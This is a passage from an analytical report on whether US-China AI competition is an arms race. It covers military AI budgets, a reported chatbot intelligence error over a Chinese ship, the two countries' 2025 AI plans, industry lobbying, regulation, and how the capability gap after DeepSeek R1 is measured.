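Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's condition about rivalry but not the one about spending. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In October 2025 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the share was roughly 1 percent. He calls the contest an "adoption competition", won by the military that works out how to use AI best. This is close to the diffusion game narrative, applied to militaries.

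His figures do not fully answer Wallace, who was concerned with growth, because they measure size, and a small item can grow very fast. One percent of the 2025 budget of about $850 billion is $8.5 billion, which is 70 percent more than in 2020. That is growth of about 11 percent a year before inflation and perhaps 7 percent after it, faster than normal but slower than an arms race. However, the estimates for both years are too rough to settle the matter.

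Military budgets also leave out most of what armed forces gain from AI, since private investors pay for frontier models. If 1 percent of the trillion dollars a year in Graylin's estimate had military value, that share would exceed the Pentagon's AI spending. Scharre replies that counting private money would make this even less of an *arms* race, because most of it has nothing to do with weapons. He is right about what investors intend, but a rival government has to worry about what the models can do. Commercial laboratories, for example, made the cryptography discoveries of December 2026.

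Scharre thinks the competition has risks, and describes it as a security dilemma over speed. If one military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. A similar dynamic in high-frequency trading has already produced "flash crashes", and Scharre worries about a "flash war". Handing decisions to software can cost little, so this kind of race could escalate considerably without showing up in Wallace's test.

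### What the Pentagon is buying

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", as quoted by the Kroc Institute. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the strategy covers everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. A Lawfare article quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

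The $1.5 trillion budget request for fiscal year 2027 followed in April. It was 42 percent larger than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), and included $75 billion for drones and defences against them. It would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a little-known office that tests such systems, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, a 240-fold increase.

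That office absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific (Breaking Defense (2026)). Replicator's founders presented it as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops, so it was a reaction to China, though not to Chinese AI. The programme had fielded hundreds of drones instead of thousands by its August 2025 deadline, according to a press review cited by DroneXL (2026).

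The $54.6 billion covers more than AI. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop (2026) described nearly the same sum as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", which includes airframes and delivering supplies under attack. A drone that a soldier steers by remote control may contain hardly any AI.

The Pentagon has not secured the money it requested for drones. The request counted on $350 billion from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27* (Defense Daily, 2026) reports that most of the new money for drones and the industrial base was in that part of the request. Leading Republicans on the committees that control spending opposed it. By June the Pentagon was considering cuts to expensive conventional weapons to protect the drones, according to *Pentagon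 Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in October, two weeks into the fiscal year. Without that money, the office might have about $5 billion, still about 20 times its 2026 budget.

AI software has done worse. In June Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that neither that order nor the $87.6 billion emergency request that followed included dedicated money for the software. Commands mostly buy it from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, which the war with Iran has drained. Lackey has a stake in this because his company sells military planning software. Still, a government that believed it was in an AI arms race would probably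 have funded the software.

The official reasons for the spending include China but are not mainly about it. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists China's "unprecedented military buildup" alongside border security and missile threats. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and discusses at length the munitions shortage that American operations exposed in 2026.

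### What the People's Liberation Army is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, divides modern warfare into three stages. Mechanised war depends on engines and armour, and "informatised" war on sensors and networks. In "intelligentised" war, AI is used throughout weapons, planning and command decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised war as on the horizon, and since 2020 the Communist Party's leaders have told the PLA to pursue all three stages at once. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it is particularly attracted to software that helps inexperienced commanders make decisions.

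It is hard to establish what AI-related equipment China's military has bought. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but the display did not show how many it has or how much they can do without an operator. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. They found that state defence companies and institutes were the largest suppliers, but many universities and young private firms also won contracts.

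China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, the same rate as in the previous two years, to about $250 billion. Foreign estimates are much higher, and the Pentagon has put the true total at 40 to 90 percent above the official figure. There is no official figure for AI spending. An earlier Georgetown study used purchase records from 2020 to estimate that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is about a third of Bloomberg Government's figure for the United States in the same year, but the Georgetown researchers could not see secret contracts, and the two estimates count different things.

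| Spending | Growth before inflation | Above 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| US defence, full request for 2027 | 42% | Yes |
| US defence, request without reconciliation money | 9% | No |
| US military AI, 2020 to 2025 | About 11% a year | Barely |
| Chinese official defence budget, 2025 | 7.2% | No |
| Chinese military AI | Unknown | Unknown |

Wallace's thresholds are for growth after inflation, and adjusting for inflation would lower the American rates by a few percentage points. Only the full request for 2027 would then clearly exceed 10 percent, and Congress may not approve it. An arms race also requires spending to accelerate on both sides at once, and China's official budget has grown steadily for years. Secret Chinese spending could be growing faster, but neither Scharre nor his critics can observe it. Public evidence therefore doesn't meet the test, though that could change if Congress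 funded the drones and China responded with a sharp increase.

### How far American behaviour shapes Chinese views

Chinese budgets provide little information, so the writings of Chinese officers and engineers are some of the best evidence on whether China reacts to the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, examined all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that had both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The articles were published between 1988 and 2022, and most of the writers worked at military institutes, universities or companies. The study combined a reading of every article with software word counts.

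Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and together they name it more often than all other countries combined. The timing also suggests that Chinese writers were reacting to the United States. They showed little interest in the subject until 2015, shortly after the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy in late 2014. Many Chinese strategists understood the strategy as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. China published its own national plan in 2017, and some analysts found it strikingly similar to the American documents.

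The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military uses. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, wrote elsewhere that a country could catch up in mechanisation by buying equipment and in informatisation with time, but might never catch up in AI "because war may not give you time".

Chinese writers saw the American military as much as a model as a threat, and most wanted to catch up with it rather than overtake it. American commentators warned that China was winning or had already won. Each side's fear of the other's progress helped justify more investment, as in a security dilemma.

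One of the events that most alarmed China was a victory in the board game Go by AlphaGo, a program built by a laboratory in London. Germany could have calmed Britain in 1909 by building fewer battleships, but the Pentagon had no control over AlphaGo. American military restraint alone therefore probably wouldn't have stopped Chinese officers from wanting AI.

The study can't show that American actions caused any particular Chinese purchase. It doesn't compare these articles with Chinese articles on submarines or fighter aircraft, which might also mention the United States more than any other country. People who write about military AI also tend to be enthusiasts. Two exceptions, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The articles are not official policy, and they end in 2022, before Replicator and the drone budgets of 2026.

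### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board it. They stopped when officials found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

This account comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, which broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relies on CNN for the incident. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not responded either, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). The story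 is plausible and detailed, but it rests on CNN's reporting alone.

Schuler summarises what CNN's sources described. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying evidence. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

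Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have taken several more steps, starting with China deciding to fight over the ship. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found none. The Chinese government was furious, but the two countries did not go to war. An armed boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection. Still, the *Yinhe* case shows that intelligence agencies can make this mistake without AI, and that China doesn't necessarily respond with force.

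The incident was an automation error, made worse by people who trusted a polished document. There is little evidence that competition with China caused it. CNN reported that American military units use different AI systems and have no single standard for checking the systems' output, which one might expect under a defence secretary who puts speed first. But no source claims that the analyst used a chatbot because of that competition, and a military at war would want fast intelligence even without it.

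Scharre's own example of a rushed weapon shows that a military can rush for reasons other than a race with a foreign rival. The developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline.

The incident also suggests that the understanding on human involvement that Bessent announced in November wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake. People asked the question, circulated the answer and sent the aircraft. The operation stopped because somebody checked the evidence.

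### Drones, distant wars and ordinary modernisation

Wars that don't set the great powers directly against each other also affect what those powers buy. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that such wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because they show which weapons work and spread knowledge of how to use them. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. American companies can supply such knowledge by accident. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who was using its Claude models to compile targeting material on American naval forces.

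Kempkey and colleagues write that "arms race dynamics are already observable", but the purchases that look like an arms race could be ordinary modernisation. If the Pentagon and the PLA both buy drones because of what they saw in Ukraine, their spending will rise together even though neither is reacting to the other. Armies outside the rivalry, across Europe and Asia, have also been buying drones since 2022, so a good part of the American and Chinese demand is probably modernisation.

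This may change, since each military will eventually have to plan against the other's drones. Kempkey and colleagues note that the effect on the risk of war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. Scharre observes that drones have helped freeze the front lines in Ukraine, because neither army can gather for an assault without the other seeing it.

### An arms race within AI, or AI as an arms race

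The claim that there is an arms race in drones or targeting software is much narrower than the claim that all AI competition is an arms race, and it supports different policies. Governments worried about particular weapons can agree to limit them, set testing standards, and keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear missiles, without restricting chatbots or medical software. Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic. He wants something like the circuit breakers that halt trading when markets move too fast, though he admits that nobody knows how to pause a war in this way.

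If the whole competition is an arms race, every chip and every good model adds to one side's arsenal. That supports denying China advanced chips and sparing American developers from regulation. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre is a vice president, makes one of the more careful cases for this kind of policy. It argues that China is unlikely to cooperate on the most dangerous uses of AI, and that if the two countries were nearly equal, each would lower its standards to get ahead. It concludes that the safest course is for the United States to seek "decisive technical superiority". But CNAS also wants Washington to keep promoting rules for military AI, so its policy still allows limits on particular weapons.

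Critics doubt that superiority is worth pursuing. The Kroc Institute warns of enormous expense and a greater risk of conflict. Lewis thinks that trying to hinder competitors can reduce America's ability to invest and innovate.

The choice between these policies depends on where military advantage comes from. If it comes from having the most capable general model, which is most plausible in cyberwarfare, commercial AI is part of the arsenal and broad controls make sense. If it comes from using AI well, as Scharre believes, a lead in models matters less. The American experience so far supports his view. The Pentagon can buy from the world's leading AI companies, yet it fielded a fraction of the drones it had planned and nearly boarded a Chinese ship because nobody had checked a chatbot's answer.

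## The American and Chinese national AI plans of 2025

In late July 2025, the United States and China published AI plans three days apart. The US government promised to win a race, while the Chinese government called for cooperation. The plans differ partly because the American one was mostly instructions to US agencies, while the Chinese one was addressed to other governments. In their domestic plans, Chinese leaders also use the language of competition.

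### What the American plan recommends

The White House's 2025 AI plan is titled *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, write that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI and must win as it won the space race. They expect whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This resembles Graylin's platform race, which has no finish line, more than it resembles the race to the Moon.

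The plan lists "recommended policy actions", which take effect only if agencies carry them out through their own rules, budgets and contracts. Most fit the innovation race narrative. Under the plan, agencies would repeal rules that hinder AI and consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related funds. They would also speed up permits for data centres, open federal land to them, and stop power plants from closing too early.

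Some measures in the American plan fit the arms race narrative. It calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and to have priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It also proposes export controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and treats denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of national security. Yet in the same month the Trump administration promised to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, so the plan was an unreliable guide to policy from the start.

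The plan also devotes more space to diffusion than its title suggests. It describes "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, as the main obstacle to getting more out of AI. It recommends sites where companies can test AI with regulators' help, retraining for workers, and access to frontier language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit. It supports open-weight models and a programme to export American AI to allies.

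The American plan never uses the words "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", but two of its measures would suit a nuclear standoff: gathering intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and building military data centres that can resist the most capable state attackers. The plan also describes the dangers of American frontier models as a likely preview of what adversaries will have, which seems to imply that rivals will catch up. That is hard to reconcile with the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that Trump calls for on its opening page.

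### What the Chinese plan asks for

China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. The plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and makes thirteen appeals to "all parties" that are not binding on China or anyone else.

Some of the appeals are fairly specific. Richer countries should help poorer ones build data centres and networks. Public services such as health care and transport should be among the first to use AI. Governments should test AI for risks, share what they learn about threats, and develop ways to recognise each other's safety assessments. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. A year later, Chinese ministries followed up with a plan for international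 cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Almost all of the Chinese plan fits the diffusion game. It doesn't mention military AI, and it treats one country's progress as good for the others. But the plan also serves Beijing's own interests. It asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which would include American chip controls, and open-source communities would help Chinese models spread.

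| Narrative | Measures in the American plan | Measures in the Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear standoff | Intelligence on foreign frontier projects, data centres hardened against states | None |
| Arms race | Faster military adoption, tighter export controls | None, and an appeal to remove technology barriers |
| Innovation race | Fewer rules, more electricity, priority for basic AI research | Joint research and shared breakthroughs |
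| Diffusion game | Worker training, test sites, AI for federal employees | AI in industry, farming and public services, infrastructure for poorer countries |

The plans conflict most directly over who should write international AI rules. Beijing wants them written mainly through the United Nations and supports the International Telecommunication Union's work on standards. The American plan names both bodies in a passage on countering Chinese influence, and says too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition.

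### China's plan of 2017

A fairer comparison with the American plan is the New Generation AI Development Plan, a domestic plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. It set targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

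China's 2030 goal of becoming the primary centre of AI innovation is zero-sum in status, because only one country can hold that position, though many can have an excellent AI industry. The goal also covers theory, technology and applications, so, like the American plan, it combines the innovation race with the diffusion game.

Chinese leaders have continued to talk this way. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 instruction to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025, three months before the Shanghai plan, Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Abiri concludes that the party's leaders see AI competition as a zero-sum contest for national survival. The remarks he quotes show rivalry and a desire for self-reliance but contain no mention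 of survival.

### What studies of official language found

*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) summarises a study that the three wrote with Daniel Lambach. The four researchers checked whether 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union described AI as a pure arms race, in which states act as single units, seek security, treat every gain as a rival's loss and regard the technology as a weapon.

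The three governments' papers mostly did not present AI development as an arms race. They alternated between zero-sum thinking and hopes of mutual gain. The governments presented themselves as organisers of networks of companies and universities, and wanted wealth and status as well as security. A Chinese document mentioned "killer bees", meaning weapons, but all three governments more often described AI as a key technology for society and the economy. Schmid and her co-authors therefore propose the term "geopolitical innovation race". PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from their research group in Darmstadt, adds that opportunities for cross-border cooperation exist but are "rarely used".

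The strategy papers they cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the American chip controls. The American plan of 2025 still fits their account of mixed motives, since it promises prosperity and national security along with dominance. But their evidence against the label "arms race" is stronger than their evidence for the new label, "geopolitical innovation race". The new label can include both competition and cooperation, and both civilian and military uses, so it is hard to think of a national AI plan that wouldn't fit it. Strategy papers are also better evidence of how governments want to appear than of how often they cooperate.

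An earlier baseline comes from 2020, when researchers at Georgetown University examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. Because the sample was in English, it can't show whether Chinese writers also described AI this way.

Yujia He and Richard Heeks have reviewed a related literature that describes an "AI cold war", a label that adds rival blocs and ideologies to the military contest. The label fits the American plan's chapter on foreign policy, which invites countries to join "America's AI alliance" and would press allies to adopt American export controls.

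### The argument that the race began as a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the more radical criticism that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a 2025 paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who tell it stand to profit through investments or lighter regulation.

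Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that Beijing has not made artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, a national priority. Most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project to build it. China's leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

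A Transformer article, based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, adds evidence from 2026. China's latest five-year plan, released in March, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't brought the country's compute under central control, which a serious state project would require. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests wide use more than a superhuman machine.

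Ó hÉigeartaigh also fears that the story could become self-fulfilling. The policy scholar Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the American plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's talk of a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This one remark describes how the plan's language could change Chinese policy, but it doesn't show that the policy changed.

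The most obvious reply is that a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two research organisations that influenced the Biden administration's policy on China. Nobody should reject the article because of its funding, or OpenAI's claims because the company may profit from them.

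A second reply is that Beijing's 2017 plan gave Americans grounds for their fears. China has since committed a lot of money to AI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the industry over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, far less than American companies spend.

A third possibility is that China is pursuing AGI in secret, as the nuclear standoff narrative would predict. Public plans can't rule this out. But Beijing refused most of the H200 chips on offer in 2026, which counts against a secret project as much as an open one. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

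Ó hÉigeartaigh is therefore probably right to call a race between the two governments to AGI a "fiction", but the word is too strong for the broader competition to lead in AI, which Beijing has openly entered. He and Loke accept that some competition and rivalry are inevitable for now, so the disagreement is narrower than "fiction" suggests. It matters mainly because American companies and officials often use evidence of the broader competition to justify policies that only a race to AGI would require.

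### How companies used the race in lobbying

American companies have cited China to support many kinds of requests. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

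Opponents of AI regulation later made this argument routinely. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House invited comments on its coming AI plan in 2025, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and in connection with every proposal. One proposal, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also gives as an example, was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might give China "global AI superiority".

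Companies use the race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic cites it in favour of chip controls, whereas Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports a similar split at a conference in Washington. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that controls on the most advanced chips should stay but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology.

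The company's interests don't prove its policy wrong, but they show that the race alone isn't enough to determine which policy is right. A company that wants fewer rules still has to explain how, and by how much, a particular rule would slow it down.

The lobbying has had mixed results. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter safety law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Advertisements quoted by Lawfare promoted the ban with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Three weeks later the AI Action Plan revived the idea in a milder form, suggesting that agencies limit funding to states with burdensome AI laws. The plan did not take up OpenAI's request on copyright.

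Samm Sacks describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Senate vote suggests this is an exaggeration.

### What an innovation race would require

A government that believed in the innovation race would spend more on research, expand the power supply, attract skilled immigrants and remove rules that slow its developers without much benefit. It would presumably do all four, since each addresses a different bottleneck, but American policy has pursued only some of them.

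The American plan calls for investment in new approaches to AI and involves the National Science Foundation in many of its projects. Two months earlier, the administration had asked Congress to cut that agency's budget by more than half for 2026. Companies can pay for much of the work on today's models, but they have less reason to fund basic research that might help competitors or take decades to pay off.

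The American plan is most convincing on power. It notes that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It proposes keeping existing plants open, getting more out of existing power lines and connecting new sources faster. The new sources it names are geothermal energy, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion. It leaves out solar power, which supplied most of the generating capacity that the United States added in 2024, so speed cannot have been the government's only aim.

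The American plan does not address skilled immigration, although Abiri cites an estimate that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Each of these researchers who moves to an American laboratory adds to the US workforce and is no longer available to Chinese laboratories. In September 2025 Trump made recruiting from abroad more expensive by imposing a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers.

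The American plan opens with deregulation, the measure that companies have lobbied for most and the one that costs the government the least.

The administration thus adopted the parts of the innovation race narrative that suited its existing politics, which suggests that the race was not the main reason for some of these choices. Its officials may still believe in the race, since governments seldom follow any strategy completely.

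### Whether regulation loses races

Senator Ted Cruz argued at the Axios conference that beating China should take priority over regulating AI. Abiri points out that his argument depends on three assumptions: that a faster start produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down substantially (the easiest of the three to test), and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

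China fits poorly with Cruz's argument that regulation loses races. Its developers face more checks before release than American ones do. They need government approval for public chatbots and must follow political content rules. They also have much less compute, yet by the usual Western estimate they are only about six months behind.

Beijing seems to think that rules can slow AI development. In 2023, according to Abiri, its regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for all generative AI services and an unrealistic demand that the output be true. They kept the security assessments and the political rules. The sensible lesson is that some rules are much more burdensome than others, and a government can remove the worst without giving up oversight.

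It is difficult to tell how much regulation has held back AI in Europe, which supporters of light regulation often cite because it has strict digital rules and few frontier developers. Europe was already behind when the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Older European rules may have contributed, but smaller investment funds, expensive electricity and a divided market may have as well.

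Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. As an example, he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also received generous subsidies, so they are weak evidence that rules alone have this effect. A research review he cites reaches a more cautious conclusion, that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. AI developers may respond differently to regulation, since they release products much faster than factories change equipment.

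How much a safety rule shrinks a country's AI lead depends on whether it delays only the release of models or also their development. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, produces a new generation of models every six months, and must test each one for safety for 30 days, the longest period of early access that the US government asked developers for in June 2026. If the tests delay only the release while work on the next generation continues, the lead in released products shrinks once, from six months to five. If the tests also stop work on the next generation, each generation takes seven months instead of six. The leader then loses about 1.7 months a year to an unregulated rival, and the lead is gone after three and a half years.

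Even the first figure may be too high, because a later release can also slow a follower who learns from the leader's released models. The second figure is a real loss, and anyone who wants to regulate development should admit it. That loss would be justified only if the tests prevented something worse than losing the lead, or if the rival accepted similar limits.

A company can also lose a race because of an accident. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year, which left Waymo without its main American competitor.

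The AI Action Plan acknowledges that too few rules can be a problem. It attributes slow AI adoption in sectors such as health care partly to a complex regulatory landscape, but also to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that doesn't know who is liable for an AI system's mistakes may not buy one, however quickly the developer released it. The plan would also require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises.

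## DeepSeek R1 and the gap between American and Chinese models since

To judge whether a rule would make America lose its lead, people need an estimate of how large the lead is. During 2026, estimates of the capability gap between American and Chinese models ranged from a couple of weeks to a year. The size of the gap became a popular question after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a small laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called R1.

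### What R1 could do and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, it solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2 percent. DeepSeek started from an existing model, V3, and had it attempt each training problem many times. A program checked the final answers, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the average for that problem. An early version that DeepSeek trained only this way improved from 15.6 percent to 71 percent on the same competition, without worked solutions to imitate. OpenAI charged for o1 and hid most of its reasoning, whereas DeepSeek explained its method and let anyone download the model's parameters.

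Press reports often put R1's cost at less than $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's earlier report on V3. The company multiplied 2.79 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million, and noted that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on chips in total. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, calculated the same way.

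Outside estimates suggest DeepSeek's efficiency was real, though TIME describes the company's claims about how few chips it needed as "hotly contested". Epoch AI puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Elon Musk's company xAI used almost 90 times as much computation as DeepSeek to train Grok 3, which came out a month after R1 and got about the same score on Epoch's index of general capability. Some of that difference in efficiency arises because Epoch tested a version of Grok 3 that didn't reason at length before answering.

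American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss at $1 trillion. Investors feared that if good models needed so few chips, the companies selling and buying chips were worth less than they had thought. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and politicians, including the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, repeated the phrase. Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call".

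"Sputnik moment" is a poor description of R1. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, whereas DeepSeek matched a kind of model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. Sputnik was also a state project. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that Beijing hardly knew about DeepSeek before its models became famous, and that officials at first rebuked its founder for giving away something so good. The phrase is still a natural one for anybody who wants the government to fund innovation, because Sputnik led the United States to create NASA and spend heavily on science education.

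### How to turn test scores into months

R1's measured lag behind American models depends on which model an analyst compares it with. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. R1 scored 139.3, which falls between the 136.6 of OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, and the 142.7 of the full o1, released on 17 December.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes several ways to measure R1's lag. R1 is just over four months behind if counted from the weaker American model and one month behind if counted from the stronger one. A straight line between the two puts an American model of R1's ability in late October, a lag of about three months. Another method is to fit a trend to each country's best models and compare the trends, which smooths out lucky releases but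 may also hide a real change of pace.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school examinations. It treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts every model and every task on the same scale. CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which scored 800 on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI matched V4 Pro's level to that of GPT-5, an American model that was then eight months old.

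All these figures are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it is longer if the follower improves more slowly. Using Epoch's method, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of about five months for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. The forward-looking estimate for Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview was almost nine months.

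| Date | Chinese model | Measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Epoch AI's scores, straight line between American models | About 3 months |
| Late 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Epoch AI's scores, compared with Gemini 3 Pro | About 7 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months |
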